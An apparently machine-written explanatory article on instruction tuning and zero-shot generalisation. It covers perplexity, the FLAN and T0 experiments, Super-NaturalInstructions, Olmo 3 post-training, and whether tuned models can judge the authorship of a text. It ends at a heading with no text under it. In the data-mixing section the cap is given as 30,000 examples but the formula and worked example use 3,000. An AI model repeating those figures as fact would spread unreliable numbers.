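# Instruction tuning, zero-shot generalisation, and whether tuned language models can judge authorship and authenticity

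## Base models, tuned models and three kinds of judgement

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on tasks described in plain words, each paired with a suitable response. A tuned model can often carry out a task it wasn't trained on from the description alone, which is a large part of why chat assistants can handle requests their developers didn't foresee. People now also use these models to grade answers, tell a student's essay from a chatbot's, or spot a forgery. It is less clear whether the ability to follow new instructions extends to these judgements, and the answer depends on how the models work and on the kind of judgement.

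### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Chatbots produce all their text by repeatedly picking a token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the end and running the model again on the longer text. If the token picked in the example is "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02.

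The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers train the model to predict each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, using the tokens before it. When the model predicts poorly, the training procedure adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, to make the right token more probable next time. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

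### Probability, perplexity and entropy

The probability that a model gives a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gave the tokens one after another. In the example, the continuation "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, while "all of" gets 0.44 × 0.02, or about 0.009. Such products shrink as a text grows, so a long text looks improbable beside a short one whatever its content. Perplexity corrects for length. For a text of N tokens it is

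perplexity = (probability of the text)^(−1/N)

and a low value means that the text was easy to predict. "All the" has a perplexity of about 1.7 and "all of" a perplexity of about 10.7.

One can read perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among at each step. The same textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* explains this with a toy language of three words: red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language. A second model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue". On "blue blue blue blue red" its perplexity rises to 6.6, much worse than the first model's, because it gives most of its probability to red, which appears only once.

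Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is before the next token arrives. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible tokens, and measured in bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and complete certainty gives 0. In the example, the entropy after "So long and thanks for" is 1.75 bits. Once "all" is added, it falls to 1.02 bits because most of the probability is now on "the".

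Perplexity is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p over the tokens that actually occurred. If tokens occur at the rates the model predicts, that average approaches the entropy. The two measures diverge when a text departs from the prediction. For example, when "of" followed "all", entropy was low because the model had put most of the probability on other words, and perplexity was high because "of" was not one of them.

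Both numbers depend on the model as well as the text, and the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. A text can have low perplexity because its prose is formulaic, because it was in the model's training data, or because the model generated it. Anyone who wants to infer where a text came from has to distinguish between these causes.

### From a base model to a tuned one

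A prompt is the text a user gives a model to get it to do something. A base model simply continues the prompt, and the most likely continuation of a request is sometimes another request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compared GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, with InstructGPT, a tuned version of it. Both models were given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT began its answer with "People went to the moon".

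Base models can still do useful work if the user arranges the prompt so that the answer is the natural continuation. A question followed by "A:" is often enough, because the web is full of question-and-answer lists. Adding a few solved examples helps more. This is called few-shot prompting, while prompting with the task description alone is called zero-shot. The examples change only the text that the prediction depends on, not the model's parameters. They seem to convey mostly the task and the answer format, since, as Jurafsky and Martin note, even examples with wrong answers can improve results.

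The zero-shot ability of base models grew quickly with size. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) reports that GPT-2 answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions correctly without examples, though its wrong answers were of the right kind, naming a state or an actor when the question asked for one. With GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, zero-shot prompting began to work well, and few-shot prompting matched specially trained systems on certain tasks.

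"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, not the training. A tuned model that classifies film reviews zero-shot may have been trained on thousands of labelled reviews during tuning. It is harder to establish that a task was unseen, meaning that it was kept out of the tuning data, than that a prompt was zero-shot.

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining, and it usually runs in this order:

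- **Supervised tuning.** This is instruction tuning proper. The developers collect instructions with good responses and continue the next-token training on them, but they correct the model only on the tokens of the response. People write some of the data by hand. Much of the rest comes from older labelled datasets that researchers pour into templates, as in FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google.
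- **Preference training.** Here the data are prompts with two or more responses and a ranking. In the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, human labellers ranked the outputs, a separate reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then pushed the main model towards responses that the reward model scored highly.
- **Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.** The model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The check can also concern form alone, for instance whether an essay contains three required words.

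The reward model in the second stage is itself a judge. For a prompt x with a preferred response y and a rejected response y′, its training minimises −log σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where r is the score and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the labellers don't have to agree on an absolute scale.

A tuned model is any model that has had the supervised stage, with or without the other two. The term covers both a 2021 model with supervised tuning only and a 2026 chat assistant with all three stages, and an experimental finding about one may not carry over to the other.

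### Labels, quality and provenance

In a discriminative judgement, a model chooses among given items or classifies them, rather than producing something new. It still does this by next-token prediction. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt is "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", and the answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher probability as the next token. The term "judgement" covers at least three different things, although any judgement with a short answer can be made this way.

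The simplest kind of judgement is assigning a label that the task defines. In textual entailment, for instance, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "Jimmy Smith played college football at the University of Colorado" implies that the university has a college football team. The two sentences, the rules of the task and a little common knowledge are enough to determine the answer. Tuned models have often been trained directly on this task. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, note that Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of some 1,600 tuning tasks, contains 25 separate entailment datasets.

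Judging quality means saying which of two answers is better. The judgement rests on somebody's preference, and preferences are an imperfect guide to truth. One pair in a public preference dataset concerns whether ketchup is a smoothie, given that tomatoes are fruits. The labellers preferred a reply that falsely claimed Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies" to a bare "Yes". Preference training supplies many such comparisons, but in OpenAI's method the reward model learns to compare, while the tuned model learns to write what the reward model scores highly. The tuned model may also become a decent critic, though the procedure doesn't require it to state which of two answers is better.

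Provenance is where a text came from, such as a particular author or model, or more broadly a person or a machine. The right answer is a fact about the text's history, which may leave no trace in the text itself. A person and a chatbot can both write "Thank you for your email", and close reading cannot show which of them wrote it. Longer texts usually offer more clues, such as habits of vocabulary, rhythm and punctuation, but these do not define the right answer in the way that the meaning of two sentences defines whether one entails the other.

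Authorship labels are probably rare in tuning data. The big collections mainly cover question answering, translation, summarisation, paraphrase, sentiment and entailment, not authorship. This is inferred from the usual contents of such collections, not from a count. If it is right, a tuned model has trained on many entailment examples but must answer "Who wrote this?" using whatever it learned elsewhere. There is also a risk that a model asked which of two poems is by a human will in effect pick the better poem. Its score would then depend on how good the human poets were.

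Pretraining may still supply some of what a provenance judgement needs, since a model that picks up an author's habits will predict the rest of the page better. Even very crude models learn a good deal of this. *N-gram Language Models* describes models that only count short word sequences, one set built from Shakespeare's works and another from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences generated by the two sets share hardly any phrases. If the models had a common vocabulary, one could guess the source of a new passage by checking which model gives it the lower perplexity, without asking either model a question.

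Researchers therefore distinguish explicit from implicit recognition. A model shows explicit recognition when it correctly answers a question about a text's origin. It shows implicit recognition when its probabilities or internal states differ between texts of different origin. A model can show implicit recognition without explicit recognition, because it must also use that difference to answer correctly, and tuning may never have taught it to do so.

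### How to score a judge

The most common measure is accuracy, the share of items a judge gets right on a test set it was not trained on. Accuracy means little without a baseline such as the score expected from guessing, which is 50% when a judge picks between two texts and 10% when it picks among ten candidate authors. It can also mislead when the test set is unbalanced. If people wrote 190 of 200 essays, a program that always answers "human" is 95% accurate but detects none of the machine-written essays.

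A detector of machine-written text can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human text that it flags, and a false negative is a machine text that it misses. Suppose it reads 100 essays of each kind and flags 80 of the machine essays and 10 of the human ones. Its accuracy is 85%, its false positive rate 10% and its false negative rate 20%. A teacher who might accuse a student will care most about the false positive rate, while a spam filter's operator may care more about the false negative rate. How far one can trust a single flag also depends on what share of the texts are machine-written.

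Many judges produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as "yes". A lower threshold catches more machine texts but also flags more innocent people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of machine texts caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

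Accuracy and AUC can differ widely for the same model. For example, a model asked whether a machine wrote a text might give "yes" a probability of 0.4 for every machine text and 0.1 for every human text, with the remainder on "no". If it always outputs the more probable answer, it outputs "no" every time, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. The AUC of its probabilities is 1, because "yes" is always more probable for machine texts than for human ones. An experiment that recorded only the answers would not detect this difference.

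## The FLAN experiment and how instruction tuning works

The FLAN experiment was an early large-scale test of instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a base model with 137 billion parameters, tuned it on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and tested it on kinds of task left out of the tuning. FLAN had only the supervised stage, so the experiment shows fairly cleanly what supervised tuning does on its own.

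The base model, LaMDA-PT, had learned to predict text from about 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Like GPT-3 in the moon-landing example, it did not follow a simple instruction. When the researchers asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

### Turning datasets into instructions

Writing instructions and answers for many tasks from scratch would have taken a lot of work, so the team took 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. The largest were summarisation with 11 datasets, translation with eight and entailment with seven. Others covered sentiment, paraphrase, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, factual questions without a source text, and working out what a pronoun refers to. No cluster dealt with where a text came from, so the suspicion that authorship labels are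 rare in tuning data is correct, at least for this collection.

An entailment dataset stores a premise, a hypothesis and a label. In one example, the premise reports that the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov set a record by spending 438 days in space, the hypothesis is that Russians hold the record for the longest stay, and the label is "entailment". To turn such examples into instructions, the researchers wrote templates with slots for the two sentences. One template gives the premise and asks whether the hypothesis follows from it. Another asks the model to read both sentences and determine whether it can infer the hypothesis from the premise. The answer to both is "yes". Each dataset had ten templates, and the software picked one at random for each example.

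Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task. For film reviews, most templates supplied a review and asked for its sentiment, but a reversed template asked the model to write a review. The same labelled data could therefore train the model both to judge sentiment and to write reviews.

For classification tasks, the FLAN team also ended each prompt with the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers, so that the model would put its probability on those words. Without the list, comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers can pick the wrong one, because a model may split its probability among several ways of saying yes. Suppose it gives "no" a probability of 0.3, "yes" 0.2, and "true", "correct" and similar replies another 0.3 in total. The affirmative replies add up to 0.5, but the comparison picks "no" because "yes" is the only one of them it counts.

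### Mixing the datasets

Some of the datasets were far larger than others and would have dominated the training if the team had sampled examples in proportion to size. The team used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, and it set the share of training that dataset i received to

w_i = min(n_i, 3000) / Σ_j min(n_j, 3000)

where n_i is the number of examples in the dataset. Take three datasets with 500, 2,500 and 400,000 examples. The first cap cuts the third dataset to 30,000. The formula then gives weights of 500/6,000, 2,500/6,000 and 3,000/6,000, or about 8%, 42% and 50%. Sampling in proportion to the capped sizes would have given the largest dataset 91% of the training and the smallest 1.5%. The cost is repetition, since each example in the smallest dataset comes up ten times as often as each example in the largest.

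Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each and took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. It used at most 250 million tokens, or roughly one for every 10,000 in the pretraining corpus.

### The loss, and whether to train on the prompt

For an instruction x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, instruction tuning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the response:

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

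Suppose the instruction asks for a French translation of "The dog runs", the response is "Le chien court", and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, and the loss is −ln 0.16, or about 1.83. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. The training is still next-token prediction, and it lowers the perplexity of good responses given the instruction. The model comes to treat x as an instruction because doing so makes the response easier to predict, even though nothing in the formula marks x as one.

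The sum covers only the response. Developers call this masking the prompt, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for it. The model is meant to answer the user's question rather than predict it, and including the prompt in the loss wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

There is a case on the other side. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues that a model trained without any signal from prompts may cope badly with new ones, and that full weight on the responses may overfit the model to common response patterns. Its alternative gives the two parts separate weights:

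L = −(λ_p Σ log p(prompt tokens) + λ_r Σ log p(response tokens)) / N

where N is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. Weights of 0 and 1 give the usual loss, and weights of 1 and 1 simply continue pretraining on the instruction data.

The choice seems to matter most when responses are short. A FLAN-style entailment example might have a hundred prompt tokens and one answer token, so the masked loss is computed on only about one token in a hundred. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the prompt's weight in the loss on data with short responses. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice tests and short answers, while weights near 1 did better on long generated texts. Masking remains the convention, but the evidence for it as a general rule is weaker than its popularity suggests.

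### The held-out-cluster test

Some earlier studies counted a task as unseen if its dataset was missing from the training data, so a model could be tuned on one entailment dataset and tested on another. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. They tuned one model without the entailment cluster to test entailment, then started again from LaMDA-PT and tuned another without translation to test translation. The published scores for "FLAN" therefore come from several models, each tuned with different clusters left out.

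The researchers also removed closely related tasks from training. When testing entailment, for instance, they dropped paraphrase, because two sentences that paraphrase each other also entail each other. They conceded that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective. The rule also doesn't hold out answer formats. A model that had never trained on entailment had still trained on other prompts ending in OPTIONS and a list, so some of its improvement could come from practice with that format.

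Test items could also have appeared in the pretraining data. The team looked for overlapping word sequences and re-scored FLAN on the items without any. Its scores on these items were not systematically lower, although some datasets had very few of them.

### Gains and losses against the same base model

The most informative comparison is between FLAN and LaMDA-PT, because they differ only in tuning. The table gives zero-shot scores, with FLAN's averaged over the templates. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, where the score is BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100.

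| Dataset | What the model has to do | LaMDA-PT | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Label a film review positive or negative | 51.0 | 92.6 |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 34.9 | 72.1 |
| OpenBookQA | Pick one of four answers to a science question | 41.8 | 77.4 |
| CB | Judge entailment, with three labels | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| RTE | Judge entailment, with two labels | 73.3 | 78.3 |
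| TriviaQA | Answer a factual question from memory | 21.9 | 66.5 |
| WMT'14 | Translate French into English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 35.5 |
| StoryCloze | Pick the right ending for a short story | 79.5 | 92.2 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of a text | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story | 87.8 | 67.8 |

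Many of the gains are in label judgements: sentiment, paraphrase, entailment and multiple choice. FLAN beat its base model, LaMDA-PT, on all ten entailment datasets in the results without being tuned on entailment. On MNLI, a large entailment dataset with three labels, FLAN scored 51.1. LaMDA-PT scored 35.7, barely above chance, while a model trained for the task reached 92.2, far above FLAN.

On some tasks, the base model could do well with only a better prompt. Five solved examples in the prompt raised LaMDA-PT's score from 51.0 to 92.3 on SST-2, matching zero-shot FLAN, and from 7.2 to 34.7 on French-to-English translation. On these tasks, FLAN mainly gained the ability to identify the task from an instruction. But on OpenBookQA, ten examples raised LaMDA-PT's score only to 50.6, far below FLAN's 77.4.

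More careful prompting of LaMDA-PT might have narrowed its gap with FLAN in any of these comparisons. LaMDA-PT scored near zero on most generation tasks when given FLAN's instructions, so the team used prompts that OpenAI had designed for GPT-3, without adapting them.

FLAN also beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets, and few-shot GPT-3 on ten. Where labelled validation data existed, these counts use the template that scored best on it, so they slightly overstate FLAN's zero-shot performance. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so the comparison is weaker evidence of the effect of tuning.

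### Why some tasks gained nothing

On five of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, FLAN's average score was within about a point of the base model's. Wei and colleagues explain that many of these tasks ask the model to finish a sentence or paragraph, which it already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds almost no information. Tuning helps more with entailment because web pages seldom contain a premise followed by a hypothesis and a verdict, so a base model has seen few examples of the format before tuning trains it to treat the prompt as a question.

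The explanation fits HellaSwag well but StoryCloze less well, since picking the end of a story is also close to text prediction, yet FLAN gained almost 13 points on it. Having both endings listed as options may have helped FLAN, whereas a base model scores each ending separately. Redundant instructions would explain why FLAN didn't improve on ReCoRD, but they don't obviously explain why it lost 20 points. Tuning, or the switch to an instruction format, apparently interfered with something the base model did well. Adding examples to the prompt brought FLAN's score back up only to 77.0.

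In BoolQ, a third case, the model answers ordinary questions about a passage. LaMDA-PT already scored 81.0 on it, so there was less room for improvement.

### What the gains depend on

The researchers next held out entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book questions, and added the other seven clusters to the tuning one at a time, starting with those that had the most datasets. In the published version of the FLAN paper (2022), the average score on the held-out clusters rose from 49.9 with summarisation alone to 63.5 with all seven, and it was still rising when the last was added. Only sentiment failed to raise the average, which was 59.3 before it was added and 59.2 after. So practice at one kind of label judgement does not automatically improve others, although the fixed order of the clusters makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

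Adding clusters also increased the number of datasets from 11 to 39. A separate test kept the seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved held-out performance by almost 10% on average. The number of templates per dataset made hardly any difference. This surprised the team, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

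Model size affected the results more than anything else the team tried. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below. The team suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general. The threshold is specific to this set-up. T0, an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, gained from similar training in the same year, and developers now routinely tune models with 7 billion parameters.

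It was also possible that the instructions themselves did nothing, and that training on many tasks at once was enough. To find out, the researchers tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, so that "The dog runs." led straight to "Le chien court." They tuned another with only the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. The scores are averages over four held-out clusters:

| Prompts during tuning | Prompts during the test | Average score |
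|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 37.3 |

LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores on the same datasets, averaged the same way, come to about 38. Tuning on dozens of tasks without identifying them therefore left the average roughly unchanged. Adding names produced about half of the gain, and using instructions produced the rest. Only entailment seems to break this pattern, since the model tuned and tested with names scored 60.2 there and FLAN scored 56.2. But that lead comes largely from CB, which has only 56 test items.

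The experiment shows that a model has to see instructions during tuning to use them later, but not that it follows their exact wording closely. FLAN failed at returning the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. Its judgements also varied with the phrasing of equivalent prompts. On CB, FLAN averaged 64.1 across templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and reached 83.9 with the best one. Including solved examples in the prompt reduced the standard deviation to 4.4. If a tuned model is tested as a judge with a single prompt, its score is likely to depend partly on how that prompt is phrased.

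To remove the effect of wording, a last experiment replaced the written prompt with a short sequence of trained numerical vectors and left the model's parameters unchanged. With the best prompts trained on 32 RTE examples, LaMDA-PT scored 52.4, close to chance, and FLAN scored 83.0, although FLAN had not been tuned on any entailment data. With the full training set, the scores were 82.0 and 91.7. Instruction tuning therefore improves more than the model's understanding of requests in plain English.

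### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use old datasets in templates, but no longer rely mainly on them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose training data are public for every stage. The supervised data for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, contain 2,152,112 prompts. Only 89,981 of these, about 4%, come from FLAN. Another 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and 227,579 are examples of using external tools. Much of the rest covers mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and safety.

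Other language models write many of the responses. For the chat version, the team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the team used responses from the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. For some programming problems, it generated up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those that passed automatically written tests.

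The team then filters the examples, discarding those with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, and those that mention other model developers. The reasoning data include 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity, out of nearly 2.3 million. This bears on whether a model can recognise its own writing, because what it says about its identity may not match the origins of its writing style. Much of the text that Olmo 3 learned to imitate was written by other models, with overt signs of their identity filtered out, while its answers about who it is probably owe more to a few hundred examples.

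To choose the mixture, the researchers start with 100,000 examples, add one category at a time and retrain. In these trials, which used the earlier OLMo 2 model, FLAN-style tasks still helped, mostly on tests that resemble them. Adding FLAN data raised the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 30.3. Most of the gain came from school arithmetic and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 29.5 to 35.0. Chat quality did not change. Adding WildChat raised the chat score from 5.8 to 19.2 and barely changed the BIG-Bench Hard score.

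Finally, the team removes training examples that overlap with the benchmarks. It compares eight-token sequences and treats a test item as contaminated if at least half of its sequences also occur in a training example. This safeguard is much weaker than FLAN's because it removes copies of test questions but leaves in other questions of the same type. A good benchmark score for a current model therefore doesn't show that the model can do a type of task it never trained on.

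For preference training, Ettinger and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on ranked pairs of responses without a separate reward model. In many pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model is usually better. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the team limited the difference in length between paired responses to 100 tokens in its chat data. Developers thus rely partly on a tuned model's judgement of quality, including its biases, to make the next tuned model.

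In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. Programs do most of the checking, but another language model grades open-ended chat. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter chat model, Olmo 3.1 Instruct, changed as follows:

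| Test | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Familiar format constraints (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| New format constraints (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Chat, graded by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

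General knowledge barely changed after the supervised stage, while mathematics improved sevenfold. A finding about a current "instruction-tuned" model may therefore have little to do with instruction tuning itself. The two rows on format constraints, such as a required number of words, also show that the model follows familiar kinds of instructions much more reliably. The reinforcement learning data used IFEval-style constraints, and the model satisfies these more than twice as often as the new ones.

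The recipe was still in use in late 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model trained on, tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on the same supervised collection for two epochs, or passes through the data. It then ran one epoch of DPO and 450 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of eight answers, starting each from the Olmo checkpoint for the preceding stage. The Olmo team had started its chat model from the supervised reasoning model instead of the base model, which raised the average score in a trial at 7 billion parameters from 44.5 to 47.8.

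Base models have also changed since FLAN. Late in the pretraining of Olmo 3 Base, its developers added instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. LaMDA-PT had no such preparation, so comparing it with FLAN came close to isolating the effect of instruction tuning. Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct would understate that effect, because the base model has already been trained on some instructions.

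## How far tuned models generalise to unseen tasks

FLAN improved on kinds of task that its team had left out of the tuning. Other researchers soon reported similar results for "unseen" tasks, but they drew the line between seen and unseen in different places, and a model can generalise in one sense and fail in another. Take the task of detecting sarcasm. At least five things about it could be new to a tuned model:

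| What is new | What the tuning data contained | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Tweets labelled sarcastic or sincere | The same question about news headlines |
| Task type | Translation, summaries and entailment, but nothing about tone | "Is this tweet sarcastic?" |
| Wording | Tweets with the question "Is this sarcastic?" | "Does the writer mean the opposite of what the tweet says?" |
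| Language | English tweets | The same question about Hindi tweets |
| Rule for answering | Tweets with the usual labels | "Answer 'sincere' if the tweet is sarcastic and 'sarcastic' if it is sincere" |

The second row is the only one in which the model had no practice at detecting sarcasm during tuning, and even that is debatable. If the tuning data included film reviews labelled positive or negative, the model may have learned to detect sarcasm without seeing any text labelled as sarcastic. It would have to notice the sarcasm in "A triumph, if you need a nap" to label that review correctly.

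### How researchers defined an unseen task

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) defines a task t as an instruction I_t with a set of inputs and outputs (X_t, Y_t), where a model M should produce y = M(I_t, x) for each input x. The task is unseen if M did not train on any of its inputs and outputs. By that definition alone, a new batch of tweets would count as a new task, but Wang, Mishra and colleagues used a stricter test. They held out 12 whole categories, containing 154 tasks, and removed from training every task built from the same source dataset as a test task. If one collection of tweets had supplied both a sarcasm detection task and a task of writing sarcastic replies, testing the first would have meant dropping the second from training.

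Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used a different rule for T0, a model from the same year as FLAN. Their paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks, mostly by format. They avoided a "commonsense" group like FLAN's because such datasets range from school science to cultural norms. They held out four tasks: entailment, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding which sense a word has in context. They chose entailment partly because most people can judge it without training.

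How to interpret a zero-shot score depends on which tasks were held out of training. FLAN's team removed paraphrase data from training before testing entailment, while T0's team kept it but held out sentence completion as too similar to entailment. T0 beat FLAN on the entailment datasets CB and RTE with less than a tenth of the parameters, but training on paraphrase data may have helped.

### T0 and new task types

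T0 started from an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model trained first to fill gaps in text and then to predict the next token. A single T0 model was tested on all four held-out tasks, whereas FLAN's scores came from several models. The researchers reported the median score over all the prompts for each dataset, so a lucky choice of wording could not inflate the result.

T0 outscored the untuned T5 on all 11 held-out datasets and matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times larger, on nine of them. The exceptions were Winogrande (a pronoun dataset) and HellaSwag, on which FLAN had gained nothing. When Sanh and colleagues removed the instruction from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median rose from 33.7% to 57.9%. This supports the FLAN team's view that instructions are redundant for continuing a text, and suggests that they can lower scores. On Winogrande, removing the instruction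 made no real difference.

Another test used 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers built to challenge language models. The tasks included solving logic grid puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. On 13 of the 14, at least one version of T0 beat all of the untuned Google models in the comparison. These tasks differ more from T0's training tasks than a new entailment dataset does from FLAN's, so the results are stronger evidence of general instruction following.

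### New wording

Sanh and colleagues collected prompts from 36 contributors and encouraged variety. One prompt for spotting duplicate questions is written as if by a website administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Training with one prompt per dataset improved held-out performance but did not reliably reduce the variation in results between differently worded prompts. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 per dataset raised the median on eight of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread on seven. FLAN's team had found almost no benefit from extra templates, perhaps because theirs were more alike.

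Robustness to wording has limits, as T0's results on Super-NaturalInstructions show. This collection contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has a definition, on average 57 words long, with examples of right and wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues trained T5 on the collection to make Tk-Instruct, plus a multilingual version, mTk-Instruct. They scored the models by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

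| Method | Parameters | 119 unseen English tasks | 35 unseen non-English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the output of a random example | – | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, untuned | 11 billion | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3, untuned | 175 billion | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 | – |
| mTk-Instruct | 13 billion | 57.1 | 66.1 |
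| Training on the test tasks themselves | 11 or 13 billion | 74.3 | 94.0 |

T0 scored only two points above the model it started from. Wang and colleagues suspect their long definitions and examples were too different from the short prompts T0 had trained on. If so, T0 could handle new tasks in a familiar style of prompt but lost much of that ability when the style changed.

The scores in the table aren't zero-shot, because each prompt contained two solved examples as well as the definition. In a separate trial, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3 when trained and tested with both, and 45.0 when trained and tested with the definition alone. A model trained only on examples scored 22.4 when tested with only a definition. Training on both largely solved this problem, with scores of 42.1 when tested with definitions alone and 49.0 with examples alone.

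The number of tasks mattered more than the amount of data for each. Performance kept rising with more tasks, up to the full 757 in the English training set, but levelled off at about 64 examples per task.

### New languages

The table's non-English scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. Copying the output of a randomly chosen example scored 50.3, so InstructGPT's 52.8 shows very little ability. The multilingual Tk-Instruct did much better, but at least 231 of its 1,271 training tasks were in other languages, since the collection has only 1,040 English tasks. The experiment therefore tested generalisation to new non-English tasks, not to languages missing from the tuning.

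*Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models* (Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a new language. The study used encoders, models that process a whole text at once and classify it instead of generating more. The researchers rewrote each possible answer as a statement and trained the encoder to judge whether the statement was true. For sarcasm, it would compare "This tweet is sarcastic" with "This tweet is sincere" and choose the one more likely to be true. After tuning in 11 languages, the best small encoder, mDeBERTa, could handle new tasks in languages outside the tuning data, provided those languages had appeared in its pretraining.

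*MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that instruction-following benchmarks mostly test English. Some of their rules don't work in every language. For example, a model can't follow a request to answer in capital letters when writing in Chinese, because Chinese script has no capital letters.

### Do only very large models benefit?

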